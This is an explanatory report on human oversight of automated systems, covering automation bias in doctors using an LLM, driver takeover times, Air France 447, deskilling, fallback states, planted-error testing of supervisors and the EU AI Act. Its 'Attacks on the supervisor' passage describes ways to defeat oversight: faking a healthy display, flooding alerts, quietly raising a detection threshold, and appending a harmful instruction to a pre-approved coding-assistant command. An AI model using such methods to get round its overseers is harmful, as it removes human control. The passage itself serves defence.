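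Displaying the system's uncertainty is a gentler form of alert. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

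The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best direct evidence for any remedy here, because both groups faced planted errors and only one saw the cues. The true benefit could be small, and the trial doesn't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light was responsible.

The display may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations to make them wrong, and other models may detect such errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If all the models make the same mistake, the doctor may see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than no light.

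### Explanations and first judgements

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that visual or written explanations of an AI system's answer do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. A radiologist can examine a particular shadow that an explanation points to on a scan, but a fluent paragraph of medical reasoning may only make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

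A hospital can test an explanation by showing it to doctors alongside both right and wrong answers. If they accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones, the explanation improves their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If they accept more of both, it has only changed their criterion, making them more willing to accept answers in general.

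Another remedy is to make people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. The German screening study used this approach for its safety-net alerts, and radiologists rejected more than half of them. An initial judgement gives people something to compare with the AI's answer and leaves a record that others can check later.

A reader who reassesses a scan with AI is not making an independent second judgement. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined how radiology residents changed their assessments of mammograms when they reviewed them again with AI. When they changed a rating, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. A reader who becomes more confident without looking at the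 scan again has no new evidence for her answer.

### Training, breaks and a second person

Training helps people use AI, but they can still miss its errors. According to KAUST, a course in AI literacy raised doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points in one randomised trial. But all the doctors in the 2025 trial of flawed ChatGPT advice had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. A hospital should not treat completion of such a course as proof that a doctor will notice a wrong diagnosis.

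Shorter watches make sense if, as Mackworth found, people begin to miss more signals after about half an hour. Before the Tempe crash, Uber required a break after four and a half hours of continuous driving. Afterwards, it limited operators to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. The new limits are an improvement, but they would not have prevented the crash, which happened after 39 minutes on public roads. Similar limits would also do little to help a radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion in the first case of the morning.

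Uber also put a second person back in each car to take notes and watch the road. The NTSB approved, because the second person can notice hazards and makes it harder for the first to watch television on the job. The second person adds a salary per car, and two people who rely on each other may both stop watching the road.

Uber already had a cheaper way to check on its operators. Its cameras recorded them, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. In the 11 months to February 2018, such reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, but it was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, not on whether she watched the road.

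## Taking over in time

A supervisor who notices an error still has to correct it before it does harm. She can do so only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time budget

The time budget runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when action can still prevent harm. The steps of taking over can overlap; for example, a driver may brake before she knows what is in the road. But a supervisor who acts before she understands the problem can make it worse.

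### A car, a screening result and a feed

At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres every second. It covers 100 metres in 3 seconds and 333 metres in 10. Under hard braking it needs about 69 metres to stop, so if a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, the driver has to start braking at least that far from it.

| Distance at which the lorry becomes visible | Time until impact | Time left to start braking |
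|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 3.0 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 200 metres | 6.0 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| 300 metres | 9.0 seconds | 6.9 seconds |

Driving researchers often measure the time budget up to the collision. At this speed, that overstates the time available by two seconds for a driver who can only brake.

A radiologist who reviews a screening result within days has ample time to correct it. If the clinic posts its letters a week after the scan, she can look twice and consult a colleague before the patient hears the result. But if software clears a scan that shows cancer and nobody reads it, the error may go unnoticed for two years, which is too long even for a slow-growing cancer.

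Staff can roll back a recommendation feed in minutes, but users will already have seen what it showed them. Suppose a fault shows violent videos a million times an hour, staff discover it after six hours, and the rollback takes ten minutes. Users will have seen them about 6.2 million times. An instant rollback would have prevented fewer than 170,000 of those views, while discovering the fault three hours sooner would have prevented 3 million.

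### How quickly drivers respond

Most measurements of takeover come from driving simulators. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. In each experiment, the automation was driving when the participant received a takeover request or met a hazard, and the researchers measured how long they took to brake, steer or press a button.

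The experiments produced 520 average times, one for each group or condition. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, enough time for a car at 120 km/h to travel about 90 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Some experiments compared two conditions directly, which gives the best evidence of what makes drivers faster or slower.

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
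| Holding a device, compared with having free hands | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Request with sound, compared with a visual signal only | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Any request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer experiments each, so they are less certain than the others.

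Drivers also take over more slowly when they are given more time. The average of 19.79 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody had a reason to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends on both how soon drivers want to take over and how soon they can.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency, such as when a car is about to leave a motorway. Twenty-six people either monitored the system or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. Reading made them slower and their times more variable. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph. A car at that speed travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

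The slowest driver might have responded much sooner if a lorry had been in front of her, so her time is a poor estimate of emergency performance. It is more useful to a manufacturer deciding how far ahead of an exit the car should signal the driver to take over.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose, to use invented figures, that drivers have 4 seconds to take over, and that 19 out of 20 do it in 2.5 seconds while the other takes 8. The average is under 2.8 seconds, well within the limit, but one driver in 20 still fails, which would mean 500 failures in 10,000 such takeovers.

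The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advises designers to consider the range of takeover times as well as the average. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, warn that individual drivers could have been much slower than the averages they collected, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

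Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied much more in conditions where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between average and spread. If holding a phone adds 1.3 seconds to the average, it probably adds considerably more to the times of the slowest drivers.

Comparing averages from different experiments can even lead to the wrong conclusion. In experiments that tested takeovers both with and without a request, drivers responded faster when they received one. Yet across all the experiments, drivers who received a request averaged 2.75 seconds, while those who received none averaged 2.40. This is probably because the experiments without requests mostly involved Level 2 systems, whose drivers were already supposed to be watching the road.

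### Most experiments announce the takeover

Of the 520 averages, 486 come from conditions with a takeover request. Requests give researchers an exact moment to start timing, and they suit Level 3 systems, which are supposed to issue them. But they mean the driver doesn't have to discover the problem herself.

In a silent failure, the driver has to notice the problem herself. The car drifts towards a barrier or fails to slow for a stationary vehicle, and nothing on the dashboard changes. A driver who never notices has no takeover time, so an average of takeover times cannot fully represent her. For example, the drivers in the Ford crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia neither braked nor steered away.

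People in a simulator also have good reason to expect trouble, because they know researchers are testing something. Even so, they were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. A driver who has commuted for a year without a failure has had no such practice. The 2.72-second figure is therefore a fair guide to how quickly an average driver responds to an alarm, but a poor one to how quickly she would detect a fault without one.

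### Taking the wheel and regaining control

Reaching for the steering wheel takes less time than working out what is happening on the road. A driver who looks up from a message has to find the other vehicles, judge their speeds and decide whether to brake or change lanes. She may touch the wheel or the brake before she has finished, and most experiments stop timing when she touches either one. Martens and Zhang stress that their meta-analysis covered takeover time, not takeover quality.

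Taking over quickly and driving well can conflict. In a 2013 simulator study by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, drivers who had less time before a hazard reacted sooner but drove worse. An earlier review of 11 experiments, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern and concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver. Another review, of 17 experiments, concluded that 10 seconds seemed adequate, though this depends on the driver and the traffic.

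Drivers can take even longer to steer steadily again. Merat, Jamson and colleagues reported in 2014 that people in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after they resumed control. A car at 120 km/h travels more than a kilometre in that time. Not every takeover needs 40 seconds, because slightly unsteady steering is seldom dangerous on an empty road. But a driver who has just taken over drives worse than usual, and the car may have handed back control because the road is difficult.

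### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), a Level 3 car must normally wait ten seconds after warning the driver to take over before it starts its stopping manoeuvre. It keeps driving in the meantime and must make the warning more insistent within the first 4 seconds. The wait gives the driver a minimum time to respond, but the danger may be less than ten seconds away. How much notice the driver gets depends on the kind of event.

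If the system knows in advance about an event that requires a takeover, such as the end of the approved road, it has to request the takeover early enough that the car can stop before that point even if the driver never responds. At 120 km/h, the car covers 333 metres during the ten-second wait for a response. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the stopping manoeuvre should normally use, takes another 139 metres. The request therefore has to come at least 472 metres ahead, unless the car slows down during the wait.

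For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or a fallen load, the car must ask the driver to take over when it detects the problem, however close it is. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself. The regulation treats a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid it. For a stationary obstacle at 120 km/h, that happens about 111 metres away, or 3.3 seconds before impact. An average driver in the meta-analysis, if asked to take over at that point, would have responded with about 20 metres left. The rules sensibly leave such emergencies to the car, though it can respond only to an obstacle it has detected.

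The regulation also requires some checks that the driver is ready, though these cannot establish that she has understood what she sees. The car must treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. When it asks her to take over, it must switch off any film or game on its own screens. If she responds by holding the wheel, it must confirm that she is attentive before it hands over control, for example by checking that she is mainly looking at the road.

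### The rules that may follow

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving, including cars that need no driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The new Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them objected.

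According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety management and its documented argument that the system is safe than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This allows different transition times for a slow bus and a fast car. But regulators must then judge whether the manufacturer's chosen time is reasonable, and a manufacturer that relies on averages could easily choose one that is too short.

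In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that a car should go directly to a safe fallback state if there is too little time for a handover. Their proposals, which the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would also require a user to respond appropriately before the car treats her as "suitably engaged". This is a better test than gaze alone, because someone who steers smoothly around a bend has shown at least some understanding of where the car is going.

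### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The pilot had announced that he had the controls about a second after the autopilot disconnected, which is an excellent takeover by the measure used in driving experiments.

BEA's *Final Report* (2012), from France's air accident investigators, describes how ice crystals first blocked the aircraft's pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed shortly by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode that still follows the pilot's commands but no longer prevents him from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.

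The captain had left the cockpit to rest, with two copilots at the controls. It was night, and they could see no horizon. The speeds on their displays dropped suddenly and did not match, while warning messages appeared and an alarm sounded. The bars on the display that normally guide the pilot vanished and reappeared several times, sometimes indicating that he should raise the nose.

The procedure for unreliable airspeed is fairly simple. The pilot holds a known nose angle and engine thrust, which keep the aircraft at a safe speed whatever the display shows. The copilots realised they had lost the speed readings but, as BEA found, did not connect this with the procedure. The flying pilot pulled the nose up instead, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed.

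The stall warning began to sound continuously about 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. It lasted 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was already falling fast with its nose up, and he had missed the events that would have explained what he saw.

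By then the stall warning had become misleading. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected the readings that triggered it, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. A confused pilot could easily conclude that lowering the nose had caused the stall.

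The aircraft went from cruising altitude to the sea in under four and a half minutes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The probes cleared within about a minute, and the engines and control surfaces worked throughout. The crew therefore had causal power in the sense discussed earlier, but did not accurately understand the situation. Both copilots were qualified, but they had not practised flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude, where the aircraft responds more sensitively than near the ground.

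### Crews that recovered

Three weeks later, on 23 June 2009, another A330, Northwest Airlines Flight 8 from Hong Kong to Tokyo, lost reliable airspeed readings over southern Japan. Its autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The crew flew by hand using the recommended thrust until reliable readings returned, and landed safely in Tokyo. The NTSB again identified ice crystals in the probes as the likely cause.

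Neither crew could repair the probes in flight, but both aircraft could still fly. The decisive difference came in the first minute, when the Northwest crew kept the nose angle and thrust close to what the aircraft needed, while the Air France pilot changed a flight path that had been safe.

The Northwest crew had some advantages, so it would be unfair to conclude that they were simply better pilots. They were flying in daylight, with the captain in the cockpit. The Air France crash had also just put faulty airspeed readings in the news, which gave them unusually good reason to recognise the problem.

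But a recent warning cannot be the whole explanation either. BEA also reviewed 13 other cases in which A330s and A340s lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews kept control, and their altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet unless they descended on purpose. So pilots could usually handle this failure. The Air France crash shows how badly a takeover can go even when most crews succeed. Judging drivers by their average response time similarly overlooks the worst cases.

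### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people find it hard to take over from a machine that usually works. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. Operators must then handle rare and difficult failures with little practice, because the machine usually does the task.

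Bainbridge argued that manual control skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for a year may perform like a beginner. Yet operators take over because something is wrong, and so need more skill than usual. They also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators in some manually controlled plants arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this.

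A person cannot easily check decisions that a computer makes faster than she can, or by methods she doesn't understand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on training. A company that automated a process to spend less on skilled staff is unlikely to want to pay for that training.

Her argument is based on industrial experience rather than an experiment, and it doesn't show that automation makes a system less safe overall. A machine that fails a hundred times less often than a person can be safer even when people handle the remaining failures badly. But an employer cannot then assume that the person is a reliable backup without testing that person.

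### Out of the loop within one session

People can lose track of a situation within minutes, much faster than they lose skill. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task. Participants had different levels of help from an expert system, from none to full automation, and then the system failed. Those with full automation had understood the situation less well before the failure and took longer to make decisions after it. These effects were smaller for participants who had kept some part in the decisions.

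Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from making decisions to watching them being made, rather than simple inattention. People who choose a route themselves have to consider why the alternatives are worse. If they only watch a system choose, they can see every answer without thinking about the reasons, so they know less that would help them choose when the system stops giving answers.

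In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments on automation and human performance. More automation generally improved performance while the system worked, and tended to reduce workload. When the system failed, people who had used more automation performed worse and had poorer situation awareness. These losses were greatest when the system chose actions as well as gathering and analysing information.

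This gives hospitals a reason to prefer software that marks a suspicious area over software that announces a diagnosis, if the two are equally accurate. They often aren't, and a hospital might reasonably accept worse performance during rare failures in return for better performance every day. It cannot determine from eighteen laboratory experiments whether that trade-off is worthwhile for a particular product. The United Nations acknowledges a similar trade-off in Regulation 171, its rules for Level 2 cars, where it notes that the better a system becomes, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it.

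### Colonoscopy without AI

The best-known medical evidence of possible skill loss is a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

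Four centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and then did some colonoscopies with it and some without. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and in 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

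If using AI caused the whole drop, doctors who lost access to it would miss an adenoma they would previously have found in about one in every 17 patients. That would be a serious problem for patients whenever the software was unavailable.

But nobody assigned the procedures to the two periods at random, so something else may have changed. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have hurried. The later patients examined without AI may also have differed from the earlier patients in ways the researchers' adjustments missed.

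The results with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI, lower than their rate without AI before the system arrived. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so a lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. If so, the same change probably explains part of the drop in detection without AI.

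Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the software to mark the screen, and so searched less actively without it. A few days of work without AI might break that habit, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. A hospital could test which explanation is right by withdrawing the software for several weeks and measuring how quickly detection recovers. The study is strong enough to justify that test but too weak to establish how much skill, if any, the doctors had lost.

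### When the system should make itself safe

Switching to a safe fallback state is usually better than handing control to the person on board when there is little time to take over, the system can detect that it has failed, and it can reach the safe state without help. The person may be asleep, distracted or out of practice.

Suppose an automated driving system reaches its limit 10,000 times. The driver takes over well 9,700 times, fails to respond 200 times, and takes the wheel but misjudges the situation 100 times. Each of these 300 failures has a one in ten chance of ending in a crash, compared with one in 500 for an automatic stop. All these figures are invented.

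| Policy | Expected crashes |
|---|---|
| Ask the driver, with no fallback | 30 |
| Always stop | 20 |
| Ask the driver, and stop if she does not respond | About 10 |

Asking the driver to take over, and stopping the car only if they don't, gives the best result here, which supports the general approach of Regulation 157. This would still be the best option if stopping were ten times as dangerous. Asking first would then cause 14 crashes, compared with 200 if the car always stopped, because the car would seldom need to stop.

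Nearly all the crashes that remain under the combined policy involve drivers who took the wheel without understanding the situation. The fallback doesn't help them, because the car has already given up control. One of the October 2026 proposals that GlobalAutoRegs describes would have the car reduce its control gradually and take it back if the driver is not driving safely. This could save a driver who swerves in confusion, but it could also overrule one who swerves to avoid something the car has not detected. The manufacturer would therefore need strong evidence about which case is more common.

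Between handing over and stopping, a system can also do as little as possible for a short time. If the A330 had held its nose angle and thrust for a minute after losing its airspeed readings, the crew would have had that minute to understand the problem. This works only if the aircraft is in a safe condition when the failure begins, as the A330 was over the Atlantic.

### When stopping is dangerous

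A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle like the lorry in the first example. A driver approaching from behind at 120 km/h who first sees it from 200 metres away has 3.9 seconds to start braking. Regulation 157 requires the car to choose the stopping place that most reduces the risk, and to change lanes to reach it if it can. But the regulation permits systems that cannot change lanes during the manoeuvre, and these stop in the lane they are in.

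Whether a stop counts as a success therefore depends on where the car ends up. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April 2026, notes that the draft rules require no report under "failure to achieve" a fallback state when a vehicle stops in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way. A manufacturer could report few such failures even if its cars regularly stopped in unsafe places. Regulators would learn more if companies recorded where each car stopped and how long it blocked the road.

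Sometimes there is nowhere safe to stop nearby. A car in wildfire smoke or on a flooding road has to leave the area, and a ship that stops its engines near a shoal can drift onto it. In such cases, continuing more slowly or asking for help early may be the best fallback. An aircraft has to reach a runway to be safe, which may take hours, so a person or an automated system has to keep flying it until then.

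Switching off screening software can also be dangerous. A hospital needs enough radiologists to return to double reading, and they need to have kept their skills. Managers can check those skills while the software still works by scheduling some sessions without it and counting what the radiologists miss.

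## Testing whether supervision works and who answers when it fails

Sessions without the software test whether radiologists can still read scans unaided, but not whether they notice the software's errors. To test that, a hospital has to plant errors and see how its staff respond. Any organisation that relies on a supervisor can run a similar test.

### Listing the failures

The organisation should begin by listing the failures the radiologist is supposed to catch, because "the radiologist oversees the AI" is too vague to test. For software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans, the list might include a missed bleed, a harmless calcium deposit marked as a bleed, and a night when no images reach the software.

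For each error, the organisation checks whether the supervisor has the information that would reveal it, the authority and skill to correct it, and enough time. If any of these is missing, supervision fails for that error, and the organisation does not need an experiment to show it.

If images stop reaching the software, it flags nothing, just as it would on a night with nothing to flag. The absence of flags may reassure radiologists even though the software has checked no scans. Displaying when the software last processed a scan would make this failure visible.

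Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting such arrangements. Users describe the task, the people and technology that oversee it, and how those people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. They complete the oversight entries separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. The table below fills in the real-time entries for a missed bleed, mostly condensed from the paper's head CT example. The last two entries are additions, because the template has no separate place for them.

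| Entry | Missed bleed on a head CT scan |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Correct the error before it harms the patient |
| Technology | Marked areas and confidence scores, which help little if the software has marked nothing |
| Person responsible | The radiologist reporting the scan |
| Authority | She can override the software and alert the stroke or neurosurgery team |
| Obstacles | Time pressure, interruptions, false reassurance from an unflagged scan |
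| Monitor | She compares the output with the scan, the patient's symptoms and earlier images |
| Assess risk | She judges how likely a bleed is and what harm a delay would do |
| Decide | She uses her own judgement, with fixed rules for escalating critical findings |
| Intervene | She corrects the report, seeks a second opinion or calls the clinical team |
| Time budget (added) | From the scan's arrival to the last moment when treatment would help, including the wait in the queue |
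| Test (added) | Old scans with known bleeds, shown without a flag |

The time entry exposes a delay in reading scans with bleeds that the software missed. The software moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's worklist, so these scans wait their ordinary turn. Suppose she opens flagged scans within 10 minutes and the rest after 90, and the surgeons need to know about a bleed within an hour. She may spot a missed bleed ten seconds after opening the scan and still be half an hour late. A test that started timing when she opened the scan would record a success. The hospital needs to limit waiting times because the radiologist can't make up for this delay by reading scans carefully.

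A completed template describes what should happen. Whether radiologists actually catch missed bleeds is a matter for measurement.

### Planting errors during ordinary work

Airports have used planted errors for decades, in a method called threat image projection. While a screener works, the X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If she reports it, the machine shows a message that the threat was artificial, and if she doesn't, it shows her what she missed. The real bag still gets its normal check, and the airport learns how often each screener catches threats during ordinary shifts.

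Other organisations can adapt the method, provided that a missed error cannot hurt anyone:

- A hospital can insert an old scan under a fictitious name and withdraw it before the report reaches a clinician.
- A robotaxi company can send a remote agent archived images of a school bus with its signals flashing, record her answer and pass it to no car.
- A social media company can show a false rise in violent recommendations on a copy of its dashboard and time how long the engineer on duty takes to start a rollback.
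- A carmaker should use a simulator or a closed track, since a planted steering error on a public road could kill somebody.

Staff should know that tests happen and what the results are for, but not when the tests will take place. If a supervisor can lose her job over one miss, she has every reason to object to anything doubtful, so the organisation has to count false alarms as well as misses. It should also record every response time, and count an error as a miss if she catches it after the time budget has run out.

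Planting errors makes errors more common, which can change how people search. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looked for a target object in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Later experiments suggested that some of those misses were hasty button presses that people would have corrected if they could. Still, a supervisor who meets a planted error every hour may be more watchful than one who meets a real error every month. That extra watchfulness is a benefit if the organisation plants errors permanently, but if it plants them for only one week a year, the results will probably overstate how well its staff catch errors the rest of the time.

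The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Screeners may learn to recognise the pictures if the library is small, and a person who invents mistakes for an AI system may not think of the ones it really makes. An archive of the system's past errors is a better source, though it contains only those somebody noticed.

Projected images test only whether a screener reads the X-ray correctly. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators got banned items through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. They tested the whole checkpoint, including passenger searches, so the result is weak evidence of how well screeners read X-rays. An airport could do well on projected images and still let most of the investigators through.

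### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose that a supervisor catches all 30 planted errors. Someone who misses one error in ten would also catch all 30 about 4% of the time, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, we solve

(1 − miss rate)ⁿ = 0.05

where n is the number of planted errors. For small miss rates the answer is close to 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 30 planted errors and no misses, the true miss rate could still be about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 with none missed.

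If the supervisor misses one or two, the test needs to be longer.

| Miss rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Errors needed if she misses none | If she misses one | If she misses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The organisation has to choose the test's length and the permitted number of misses before testing starts. If it keeps planting errors until the score looks good enough, these figures no longer apply.

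Even a very good supervisor can easily fail the strictest test. If her true miss rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, she has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 planted errors. With 628 planted errors and two misses allowed, her chance of passing rises to about 39%. A supervisor who fails may therefore still be within the limit, but the organisation hasn't shown that she is.

The required number of planted errors is also hard to reach in practice. If a hospital plants one error per 200 scans and a radiologist reads 100 scans a day, she will need 600 working days to see 300 planted errors. Planting one per 50 scans would cut this to 150 days. But if the software's own error rate is one in 200, she would then see errors five times as often as usual.

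Ten radiologists could share the 300 errors, but the result would measure only their average miss rate. If nine of them never miss an error and the tenth misses 10%, that average is 1%. The errors also have to differ from one another, since showing the same ten scans 30 times would mostly test the radiologists' memory.

Most organisations can realistically aim to detect bad supervision rather than certify excellent supervision. A supervisor who misses 30% of errors has almost no chance of catching all 30 errors in a test, so even a short test will show that she is struggling. It may also reveal a poor display or an impossible workload, which would affect anyone in her position.

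### Rehearsing a bad day

A test on a quiet afternoon shows little about how well people will supervise the software during a power cut or in a crowded emergency department. The organisation should test them at increasing workloads, planting errors at each level. Suppose a radiologist misses 5% of the software's errors at 20 scans an hour and 20% at 40 (the figures are invented). If the software's error rate stays the same, doubling her speed multiplies the errors she misses each hour by eight, because she sees twice as many errors and misses four times the proportion of them.

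Staff rehearse a lost connection by disconnecting the supervisor from the system and recording how long she takes to notice, what the system does in the meantime, and whether she can reach anyone by another route. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) recommends denying an action by default when its approvers are unreachable. That works well for a payment, which can usually wait, but a moving car or an insulin pump needs a safe fallback state because doing nothing may be dangerous.

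The organisation should use the test results to change the supervisor's role, the staffing or the conditions in which the system may operate. If radiologists catch errors at 20 scans an hour but not at 40, the hospital can hire more radiologists or limit the pace. The head CT software in Gaube and colleagues' example performs worse on scans blurred by movement or altered by surgery. If radiologists also miss the software's errors on them, the hospital can stop using it for those scans. If supervisors respond well to alarms but rarely notice errors that trigger no alarm, the organisation should stop relying on them to catch those errors and find another safeguard.

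It should then repeat the test, and do so again after any software update that changes the kinds of mistake the system makes.

### Attacks on the supervisor

The errors discussed so far were accidental or planted by the organisation itself. Gaube and colleagues warn that people can also attack the oversight arrangement, and cite a 2025 study of this risk by Ditz and colleagues.

An intruder who can alter a supervisor's display can make a failing system look healthy. One who can't may still be able to hide the real problem by flooding the supervisor with false alerts. An intruder could also steal the password of someone authorized to change the threshold for flagging scans. Raising it slightly would look like an ordinary adjustment, and the software would keep running but miss more disease.

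Some attacks on automated systems don't require a computer. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stopped, which was the safe response, and stayed there until somebody removed the cone. Enough cones at once could keep a company's remote staff too busy to help other cars.

Attackers may also exploit an approval that a supervisor has already given. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a programming assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, whose users can permanently approve a type of command. A harmful command might begin like an approved one but have an extra instruction at the end. CodeBuddy can ask for fresh approval if a command looks suspicious, but this protects the user only if the software detects the harmful command.

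Useful defences include a log of setting changes that the people who make the changes cannot edit, a second person's approval for important changes, and an independent way to check what the system is doing. An organisation can also rehearse an attack, for example by changing a threshold without telling the safety officer and timing how long she takes to find out.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

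The European Union's AI Act requires oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. It divides responsibility for that oversight between the provider, which develops or sells the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital, which uses it.

Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to

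- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The words "in a safe state" matter because switching off diagnostic software can itself be dangerous if nobody is ready to take over.

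The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A hospital that assigns oversight to a junior doctor who is afraid to contradict the software has probably not met this duty, even if the software has a well-designed override button.

Neither duty applies yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed both from their original start date of 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting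 up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

EU safety rules cover medical devices, so the 2028 date will probably apply to most diagnostic software. Systems that triage emergency patients are on the stand-alone list, so both dates may apply to one hospital. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) also lists a later deadline, in August 2030, for certain older systems intended for public authorities. Ordinary shopping and entertainment recommenders are not on the high-risk list, and cars mostly follow their own approval rules. The Act's oversight duties therefore matter more for diagnosis than for recommendation or navigation.

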